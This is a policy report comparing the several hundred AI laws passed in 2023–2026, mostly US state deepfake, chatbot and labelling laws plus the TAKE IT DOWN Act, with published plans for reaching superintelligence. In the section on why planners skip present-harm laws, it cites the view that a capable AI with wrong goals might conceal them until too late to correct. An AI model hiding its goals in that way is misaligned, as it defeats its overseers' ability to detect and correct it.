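# AI laws passed in 2023–2026 that plans for superintelligence barely mention

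## What AI laws did legislatures pass from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, legislatures passed several hundred laws about artificial intelligence (AI), most of them in the American states. The typical law addresses a harm that has already happened to someone, such as a fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl or a chatbot that befriends a suicidal teenager and makes things worse. In the same years, researchers, companies and campaign groups published plans for safely reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They mainly asked for limits on training, outside evaluation of new models and international agreements, but legislatures have enacted very little of this.

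A present-harm law is a law aimed at an AI harm that identifiable people already suffer. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is an example. Since May 2026 it has obliged online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an overview from a group that speaks for startups. (The term covers sexual or nude images of a person, real or AI-made, that someone shares without that person's consent.)

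A frontier-risk measure is a rule aimed at catastrophic harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control, from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Illinois passed one in 2026, SB 315, which requires large developers to have an outside body audit each year whether they meet their safety duties. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, treats the audit as an addition to the approach that California and New York set in 2025.

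A transition plan is a published, end-to-end proposal for how the world should get safely from today's AI to superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI published one, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It calls on governments to ban building superintelligence for twenty years, license large training runs and create international bodies to make countries comply with the limits.

Many AI laws address neither present harms nor frontier risks. For example, most tallies of AI laws count statutes that set up study committees.

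### Congress, the states and the word "enacted"

The states currently make most American law on AI, each on its own. Congress can override state laws with federal statutes, which lawyers call preemption, but it has passed very few statutes on AI. The main one is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Attempts in Congress to stop the states from legislating on AI have so far failed. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and supporters then failed to attach similar language to the annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

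After a member introduces a state bill, both chambers have to pass it (Nebraska has only one), and the governor then signs or vetoes it. Most bills die early. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), compiled for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data policy, includes bills that reached different stages. Michigan's SB 760 had passed one chamber and gone no further. Arizona's HB 2311 passed both, and the governor vetoed it. Hawaii's SB 3001 was waiting for a signature in June and was law by August. Of these three, only Hawaii's bill is "enacted" in the sense used here.

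*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counts a bill as enacted once both chambers have passed it, even if the governor has not yet acted. It reports twenty such bills for 2025, nine of which were still awaiting a governor's decision when it was published. California's governor later vetoed at least two of the nine, AB 1064 and SB 11, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

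### The counts, year by year

The broadest counts come from New York University (NYU), Stanford University and MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. NYU's figures for 2024 and 2025 appear in two reports from its Center on Technology Policy, *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024) and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). Brennen, the center's director, supplied the mid-year figure for 2026. MultiState published its figures in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Stanford's first two figures come from *Policy and Governance*, a chapter by the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, and Goodwin reports the third.

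| State AI laws enacted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | – | more than 100 | 159 | 109 |
| MultiState | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| Stanford | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |

All three show a steep rise. States passed slightly fewer laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, when NYU counted 121. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Brennen suspects that federal pressure held some states back. That is possible, but Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop.

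The number of AI bills has grown faster than the number of laws. MultiState counted fewer than 200 bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) separately counts bills aimed at the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that by 20 March 2026 NCSL's tracker already held more than 800 AI bills of all kinds from 44 states and the District of Columbia. Engine puts the session's total above 1,500. State legislators introduced nearly 250,000 bills on all subjects in a recent year, according to a count cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), so AI accounts for perhaps one bill in two hundred.

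A full-year total for 2026 is still missing. The industry association CCIA (2026) did not give one when it announced its annual overview on 1 December. The July figure of 109 is certainly too low for the year, because California was still in session then and, according to CCIA, later enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas.

Stanford's three figures add up to 330 state laws from 2023 through 2025, and NYU counted 109 in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 440. Stanford and NYU used different counting methods, so the total is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

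### What the laws are about

The largest share of these laws deals with deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound recordings of a person made or altered with AI. MultiState counts 67 deepfake laws among its 144 for 2025, nearly half. Many deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads the image but place no requirements on the company whose software produced it. Only 28 of the 144 laws placed any mandate on the private sector, and most of those applied to a single industry or use.

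Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, with duties for anyone using AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Legislators elsewhere introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues report that every one failed. In May 2026, before Colorado's law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that consists mainly of notice and disclosure rules.

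Legislatures turned to narrower subjects. The most active in 2026 was companion chatbots, conversational AIs that sustain a human-like relationship with their users. The 2025 bills on generative AI mainly concerned content labels, the visible notices or machine-readable marks that identify AI-made material. Brennen counts at least six laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Under Colorado's version, HB 1139, an insurer can't refuse coverage only because of group data that AI produced, and when AI recommends a refusal, a qualified person has to decide.

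Laws on algorithmic pricing are newer. Since 2025, New York has required sellers to disclose when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. In 2026, Connecticut, a Democratic state, and Nebraska, a Republican one, limited or regulated AI-driven dynamic pricing.

NYU counts data center laws separately and found 37 in 2025 and 28 more by July 2026. Until recently, such laws did little except grant tax breaks, but in 2026 Oklahoma required electric companies to make very large customers pay the costs they cause, Idaho limited where data centers may draw cooling water, and Washington and Maine took back some of the tax breaks. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed.

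Very few of the AI laws passed in this period address frontier risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with enacted laws on the oversight of frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut adopted only the part of the California and New York approach that protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers.

### Why the trackers disagree

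Published counts of state AI laws for 2025 range from 6 to 159. The lowest comes from an International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) tracker that covers only cross-sector bills governing private organisations. By July, 6 of the 56 bills on the tracker had passed, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Gluck and colleagues counted 20, leaving out changes to criminal law, elections, workforce training and other matters unlikely to affect AI companies. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 by late October. NYU's count of 159 includes laws on state governments' own use of AI.

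Counts of AI laws depend particularly on whether they include criminal law, because so many deepfake statutes are criminal. Trackers also categorize bills differently. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) lists 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes for the whole year, fewer than the number of deepfake laws MultiState counts. Many of the same bills are presumably in the Florida report's child safety or consumer protection categories.

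Counts of the 2026 chatbot laws also differ, though on a smaller scale. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) found 11 states with such laws by June, or 12 once Hawaii signed. It counts states with a law from any year, so it includes California, whose statute dates from 2025. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives 12 states for 2026 but names only 11, the same 11 that Eichen and Leong found by June. Gluck and Fryc's tracker for FPF listed 16 enacted laws by August, 11 of them from 2026, including Hawaii's but not California's. Brennen's count of 14, which is for 2026 only, covers "companion-chatbot or similar laws". These may include measures such as Tennessee's SB 1493, which makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. The FPF tracker omits laws that apply to chatbots without defining them.

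These figures are all correct, but two of them can form a rate only if the numerator and denominator come from the same list.

### Too few frontier bills, or too many failures?

By July 2026, legislatures had enacted 14 new laws on chatbots and one on frontier AI. Either legislators introduce fewer frontier bills, or those bills fail more often. The two explanations have different implications for anyone who wants more frontier-risk measures, and a rough calculation can distinguish between them.

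Brennen counts more than 100 chatbot bills, so a little under 14 percent had become law. That seems similar to the rate for all AI bills, which was 16 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, based on MultiState's totals.

Brennen gives no exact number of frontier bills, saying only that "a handful of states" introduced them. Illinois was about to enact one, which Steptoe lists as law by 3 August. That one law would give frontier bills the same success rate as chatbot bills if about seven were introduced. The rate would be 20 percent with five bills and 10 percent with ten.

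The 14-to-1 gap in laws is the product of two ratios:

gap in laws = (chatbot bills ÷ frontier bills) × (chatbot success rate ÷ frontier success rate)

If legislators introduced 100 chatbot bills and five frontier bills, the first ratio is 20 and the second is 0.7, so the whole gap comes from the number of bills. With ten frontier bills, the ratios are 10 and 1.4, and the number of bills still accounts for most of the gap. The ratios are equal, at a little under 4 each, only if legislators introduced about 27 frontier bills. A handful of states could have produced that many, but it seems unlikely.

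For 2025, one tracker covers both kinds of bill, so their success rates can be compared directly. Gluck and colleagues classified 2.9 percent of that year's bills as frontier bills and 3.8 percent as chatbot bills, or six or seven frontier bills and eight or nine chatbot bills. Two of the frontier bills became law, about 30 percent. Five of the chatbot bills passed both chambers and a governor vetoed one, so four became law, a little under half. Chatbot bills did better, but one more frontier law would have roughly closed the gap. The comparison also depends on how the bills are classified. The same chart has a separate "AI Safety" category with 5.4 percent of the bills, and if those count as frontier bills, the frontier success rate drops to about one in nine.

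The change in the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) counts between 2025 and 2026 is probably more informative than either rate. FPF found eight or nine chatbot bills in 2025 and 98 by August 2026. By November, its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126, in 37 states. The methods may differ somewhat between the two years' lists, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold rise. The share of bills that became law fell over the same period, to 11 of 98 on the August figures, so the number of chatbot laws grew because legislators introduced more bills. By contrast, frontier bills came from about five states in 2025 and a handful again in 2026.

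This evidence suggests that the gap comes mainly from how many bills legislators introduce, but the numbers are very small. A single veto in Illinois would have brought the 2026 passage rate for frontier bills to zero. Fifty more frontier bills also wouldn't necessarily yield seven more laws, because legislators tend to hold back bills they expect to lose. Frontier bills might well do worse in other states. The three states that have passed frontier laws are all large and under Democratic control, whereas of the 14 states with new chatbot laws in 2026, eight were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

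The number of laws also understates how widely frontier laws can apply. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them do business in all three states, so three statutes may bind nearly the whole American industry.

### The main laws outside the United States

Other countries have passed fewer AI laws, and several cover in one general statute what American states spread over dozens. The EU and South Korean acts below both include labelling rules and duties for the most capable models, among other provisions. The Chinese measure is a set of government rules that did not go through a legislature, but it is included because it is among the most detailed labelling regimes anywhere.

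| Jurisdiction | Law | Main subject | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Duties of online platforms; sharing intimate images, including deepfakes | Passed October 2023 |
| European Union | AI Act | General rules by level of risk; content labels; safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force August 2024, applying in stages from February 2025 |
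| Australia | Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 | Sharing sexual deepfakes | Passed August 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | High-impact uses; content labels; safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 |
| China | Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | Content labels | Issued March 2025, in force September 2025 |
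| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Research and national strategy, without penalties | Passed May 2025 |
| Italy | Law 132/2025 | National AI rules; a new crime of harmful deepfakes | Passed September 2025 |

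## How much do plans for superintelligence say about deepfakes, chatbots and labels?

Six prominent plans for superintelligence appeared between 2024 and 2026. Judging by their summaries and press accounts, none includes a rule on deepfakes, companion chatbots or content labels among its main requests to governments. The planners include campaigners, a former chief executive of Google and a company trying to build superintelligence. They disagree about most other things, including whether anyone should build it.

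The plans may still mention these subjects. A long document can name deepfakes as an example of harm, or include a minor proposal on labelling, without making either a main request, and the longest of the six runs to 90 pages and more than a dozen supplements. The comparison still shows which problems the planners chose to raise with governments.

### What the plans ask for

The longest plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Readers of the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, included Vice President JD Vance. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act in time. The project calls it Plan A because it is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast.

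Plan A centres on a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work when each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They would then trace the chips already in use, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5 percent of them. Both countries would move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could check what is running.

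Once each side can see the other's work, they together raise a shared limit on AI capability. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then work for years on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, before anyone builds more capable ones.

In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo added several conditions. AI companies would have to publish how they train their models. More companies and countries would be allowed to catch up with the leaders, so that no one holds a monopoly. If the deal collapsed, each side could also destroy the data centres built after it was made, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. In this story, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and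 a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

Kokotajlo also wants smaller steps from the US government now. The most ambitious would limit the share of computing power that AI companies may use for research, for example to 20 percent, and reserve the rest for serving customers. He also wants the government to enforce its export controls on chips or repeal them, track where chips go, and hire people who can evaluate AI models. Companies would have to publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, and employees who report dangers would get legal protection, which some states have already enacted.

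Three of the other plans would prohibit superintelligence, at least for a time. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would ban it for twenty years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research until development can proceed safely. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls for legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems and stricter liability for developers of the most dangerous ones.

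*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from national security. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter one another from pursuing destabilising AI projects, chiefly by threatening sabotage, and to keep AI that could help with hacking or making viruses away from terrorists. They also want their own country to stay competitive.

OpenAI's paper is mainly about the economy. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes a 13-page paper that proposes rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also lists a public wealth fund, social programmes that respond quickly to disruption, and faster building of the electricity grid. On its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026),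 OpenAI says it wants to start a conversation and reports more than 400 responses by June. The paper fits the definition of a transition plan less well than the others do, because its proposals deal more with the effects of superintelligence than with how to reach it safely.

For each plan, the table gives the version and whichever of its known requests, or its authors' comments on them, comes closest to laws on present harms.

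| Plan | Version | Closest point to present-harm law |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | 2024 | None among its main requests |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 2025 | Stricter liability for some developers |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Expert version, April 2025 | Keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists |
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Second version, November 2025 | Keeping current, beneficial AI applications available |
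| *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Quick support for people whom AI disrupts |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | July 2026 | Hidden bias in chatbots, as a threat to elections |

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt advances in dangerous capabilities but preserve access to today's useful AI. That AI can already produce a fake nude photograph or keep a lonely teenager talking all night, so a government could carry out the whole agreement and still need all its laws against present harms.

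Much the same is true of Plan A. Kokotajlo would make AI companies' research almost completely transparent but keep customers' conversations private. Companion-chatbot laws regulate those conversations, so the two sets of rules would hardly overlap, even within the same company.

Kokotajlo mentions chatbots and labels in the 80,000 Hours interview, but in different senses from the laws. He worries that a company could train its chatbot to favour one candidate so subtly that nobody notices, at a time when many voters get their news through AI. He also compares the AI products of the 2030s to food with an ingredients label, in that buyers would know what values a company had trained into them. The content labels that legislators have written into law identify a picture as AI-made but don't describe the values of the model that made it. Counting the words "chatbot" and "label" would therefore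 make Plan A look closer to the enacted laws than it is.

### Why the planners leave these laws out

Kokotajlo comes closest to explaining why plans for superintelligence barely mention deepfakes, chatbots and labels. He ranks loss of control as the worst of five problems that superintelligence would bring, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and, last, misuse by weak actors such as terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. He is mostly not worried about misuse by weak actors, because he expects defenders to have better AI and more money than attackers. His main exception is bioweapons, since a single effective pathogen may be impossible to stop.

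Making a sexual deepfake of a classmate would fit that last category, if any, although Kokotajlo's own examples are hacking and pathogens. His argument about defenders doesn't apply well here, because the student who makes the deepfake needs only a cheap app, and the classmate has no better-funded AI to counter it with once the picture is circulating. A companion chatbot that harms a child doesn't fit any of the five problems, because no criminal is misusing it and it has not escaped anyone's control in the sense he means.

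The planners probably care more about whether a harm is permanent than about how many victims it has. Kokotajlo argues that some failures of advanced AI would stay hidden until it was too late to fix them, because a capable system with the wrong goals might conceal them. Present harms are easier to notice. Victims and parents complain, some sue, and legislators respond, as they did several hundred times in these years. It makes sense for a plan to focus on the harms that may not be correctable. This explanation is an inference, since Kokotajlo doesn't compare these failures with deepfakes or chatbots.

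Planners with very different aims also agree that superintelligence requires more than ordinary lawmaking. OpenAI's page says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough." Alexander dismisses proposals to "regulate a little more" or a little less, arguing that nobody can regulate well without knowing what outcome they want. Plan A places modest guardrails under an alternative called Plan C, in which the United States regulates only as much as it can without losing its lead over China. Kokotajlo thinks Plan C would slow AI by a few months at most.

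Deepfake laws clearly fail this test. Even if every platform took down every intimate deepfake within 48 hours, no company would delay training its next model. The case is less clear for laws on labels and chatbots, at least if Plan A is right about what happens next. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects voters, politicians and journalists in the 2030s to rely on trustworthy AI forecasters and advisers, and it depends on this for the political will to carry out its later stages. For that to work, the public must be able to tell reliable AI from unreliable AI, and evidence from fabrication. It is doubtful that the labelling rules now in force would help much with this, but they are at least aimed at a problem the plan needs someone to solve.

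Specialisation is another possible explanation. Child-safety and consumer groups already work on present harms, so a small team of AI forecasters could reasonably assume that others had the subject covered. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, describes American domestic governance as "further outside our domains of expertise". But specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because ControlAI had campaigned against deepfakes and still left them out of the main requests in *A Narrow Path*, evidently seeing deepfakes and superintelligence as separate jobs.

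The intended readers matter too. The team behind Plan A adapted it for political readers who deal with foreign policy and national security. Its American hero is a wise president who negotiates with China. Alexander writes that the team moved a passage on how humanity might divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. They also kept the language of a race with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, defends this as the way people in Washington talk. Scher and colleagues also propose an agreement that governments would negotiate with each other.

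Documents addressed to legislators can be very different from plans for superintelligence. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, opens with a chapter on protecting children and empowering parents. Its first recommendation asks Congress to build on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The administration had its own reasons for that order, as the act was one of its signature achievements, but it evidently thought this was the way to begin when asking Congress for an AI law.

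OpenAI's priorities need a different explanation, because they include taxes and social programmes, which are matters for legislatures. The company sells a chatbot that the new laws can directly affect, so it has a commercial interest in what policymakers discuss. Critics quoted by Goldman called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI may also simply regard mass unemployment as the bigger problem. Its choice of topics alone can't show which explanation is right.

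### Does any plan explain how its laws would pass?

These reasons justify omitting a chapter on deepfakes from a plan for superintelligence, but they are weaker grounds for omitting one on legislatures. Nearly everything the planners want from the United States would at some point need a legislature's approval. A president can open talks with China and tighten export controls, but a formal treaty needs votes from two thirds of the Senate. A citizens' dividend, a new tax system or a licence for large training runs would need an act of Congress.

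Congress has become more important to Plan A since its publication. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo thought the United States should first regulate its own companies through domestic law and then invite China to match it.

Most AI bills that have become law address present harms. Planners can learn how AI bills pass by studying these laws, even if they support none of them. Few legislators introduce frontier bills, so a plan skips an essential stage if it describes the final treaty in detail but not how to find a sponsor for its first bill.

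Plan A comes closest to explaining how it would be adopted. In its scenario, AI companies grow richer and AI begins to disrupt more jobs in 2027 and 2028. By the 2028 election, voters talk about AI more than any other subject, and both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic proposals. The winner takes office in 2029 and has to choose among several plans. Plan D is to do nothing, and Plan C is to regulate lightly while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds efforts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage. Plan S is to shut everything down. The president picks Plan A.

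SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* notes that in the scenario Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which changes little. The scenario's authors seem to expect little from ordinary legislation, and they place their hopes in a crisis that makes larger measures possible.

Alexander defends this approach by citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then gets to shape the change. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument from the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted the months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in cash payments that soon followed. On this view, the legislative record of 2023–2026 is a poor guide to what Congress might do in 2029.

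This argument has merit, but the pandemic also shows that a crisis plan depends on systems that already exist. The extra unemployment benefits of 2020 went out quickly because every state already had an unemployment insurance system to pay them through. There is no comparable system for inspecting data centres or limiting research computing. The measures Kokotajlo lists for the present, such as government experts who can evaluate models, would help create one, and at least some of them need legislation before the crisis comes.

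If Kokotajlo's own forecast is right, a plan that waits for the next president may well start too late. His median estimate is that AI will be able to do all of AI research by the end of 2028. A president elected that November takes office in late January 2029, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme to build the new monitored data centres would take another six to eighteen months. Even if China agreed to the deal on inauguration day, the data centres would not be ready until some time between July 2029 and July 2030. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo points out that the two governments could switch their data centres off in the meantime, but at great cost.

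The AI Futures Project seems to be aware that its plan is unlikely to be adopted. A reply beneath *Additional research for Plan A* argues for pitching the plan to both the Trump administration and any later one, because political will should grow as AI affects more of the economy, but waiting for that might take too long. The reply also concedes that the plan "probably won't happen". In the interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. He told Axios, in *First look*, that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

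One commenter on the project's announcement found the politics the least convincing part, arguing that Kokotajlo's team assumes political leaders will come to see AI and China as a single problem, when most politicians treat them as two. The team also leaves out the option that might appeal most to angry voters, a government takeover of the AI companies. If AI becomes the main issue of an election, the simplest proposal may win, and a verified slowdown with foreign auditors is complicated. The team can reply that the scenario's candidates do compete with dramatic ideas, but nothing in that competition favours Plan A over a takeover or a complete shutdown, which the team expects much of the public to demand.

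The other plans' summaries offer even less on this. Scher and colleagues focus much of their work on verification, because governments that distrust each other will need to check compliance. This explains how an agreement would hold once it existed, but not who would vote for it. Kokotajlo thinks a limit on research computing is more feasible than people in Washington expect, but the support he mentions comes from researchers at AI companies, who have no vote in Congress. The AI Futures Project says in its follow-up post that it discussed US governance only briefly, and invites others to make better proposals.

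## What do deepfake and intimate-image laws require?

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish people who publish the images without the consent of the person depicted. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove the images, and a few newer laws ban the software that makes them. Courts have largely upheld the laws against publishing. They do not seem to have ruled on the federal removal requirement, and one court has temporarily blocked a software ban.

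### The crime of publishing

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect the same day. Nearly every state already had a law against "revenge porn". A 2022 federal statute also let victims sue whoever had shared their pictures, but it was unclear whether that statute covered deepfakes (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". It defines this as an intimate image of an identifiable person that somebody made or altered with AI or other technology, and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. "Intimate" has the same meaning as in the 2022 statute, roughly nudity or sexually explicit conduct. A faked picture of a woman in a bikini would usually not be intimate enough to count, and an obvious cartoon would not be realistic enough.

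To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly put it online without that adult's consent. They must also prove that what the forgery depicts is not a matter of public concern and that the victim had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. Finally, they must prove that the defendant intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

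If the victim is under 18, consent is irrelevant. Prosecutors instead have to show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire.

The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Offence | Victim is an adult | Victim is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
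| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The prison terms for images of minors look short because the worst cases fall under older laws on child sexual abuse material, which carry much longer sentences.

Making a sexual deepfake and keeping it is not a crime under the Act. It is less clear whether sending it to one other person is a crime, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that a private message to one person doesn't count, although at least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different section of the same statute. Courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Whether private messages count matters for schools, where pupils can share such pictures that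 way.

### One removal request, from filing to penalty

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. Suppose a 16-year-old later finds a fake nude picture of herself on an image-sharing app and files a removal request at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

The app has to be a covered platform. A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and either mainly carries material posted by its users or regularly deals in non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are services that mainly offer content they selected themselves, such as film-streaming sites. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) write in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company in another business may have to comply for a forum it runs.

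Her request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to locate the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and her contact details. A parent can file it for her. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wants platforms to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a number, and tell people what happened to it, according to a summary of its guidance on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy.

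The app has until nine on Wednesday to remove the picture. By then it must also have made reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". What counts as reasonable is unclear, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms can use hashing, in which software turns a picture into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of other uploads. Since cropping a picture can change its fingerprint, Orrick suggests tools that also recognise altered copies. The Act probably does not require these tools, because a cropped copy isn't identical to the original. If the picture has spread to other platforms, she will have to send each one a request.

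If the picture is still up on Wednesday, she can report the app on an FTC complaint site, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. The Act has no private right of action, so she cannot sue the app under it. The FTC is responsible for investigating and seeking civil penalties, which go to the Treasury rather than to her.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. One late removal may not be enough for a penalty, because the Act prohibits a failure to "reasonably comply", which leaves room for honest mistakes. If the app ignored 1,000 valid requests and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be about $53 million.

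There is also some doubt about whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part uses only the first term. The Congressional Research Service says a court could infer that Congress left forgeries out. A court could also decide that the duty covers forgeries, because the Act defines them as a kind of intimate visual depiction. This reading seems much more natural, and the FTC (2026) has adopted it, telling platforms that the duty applies to images "real or fake".

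### How the Act passed

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used software to turn ordinary photographs of girls at the school into nudes and posted them on Snapchat. Elliston Berry, then 14, was one of the girls. She and her mother spent months trying to get the pictures removed, and Snapchat acted only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened. Francesca Mani, also 14, of New Jersey, began campaigning that autumn after boys at her school made similar pictures.

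Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The Senate passed it that December, too late for the House to act before the Congress ended, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the House version.

The Senate passed the new bill by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025, meaning that no senator objected and individual votes were not recorded. Melania Trump then took up the cause and hosted a roundtable at the Capitol on 3 March (Newsday). The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April (My Privacy Blog). Two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, voted against it.

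More than 120 companies and organisations endorsed the bill, according to a congressional press release that the Congressional Research Service cites. They included Meta and Google, which would have to comply with it, as well as the US Chamber of Commerce and the country's largest police organisation.

### What prosecutors and the FTC have done

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images, and sent one woman's co-workers an AI-generated sexual video of her. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). Banning any one of these tools probably would not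 have stopped him.

In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The sentence is weak evidence of how severe the Act is, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years. The Act was also in force for only the last few weeks of his harassment, which ran from December 2024 to June 2025.

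Two arrests in May 2026 depend more directly on the new crime. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York accuses Cornelius Shannon of posting at least 360 albums of deepfakes of about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez of posting about 113 albums of about 50 women. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

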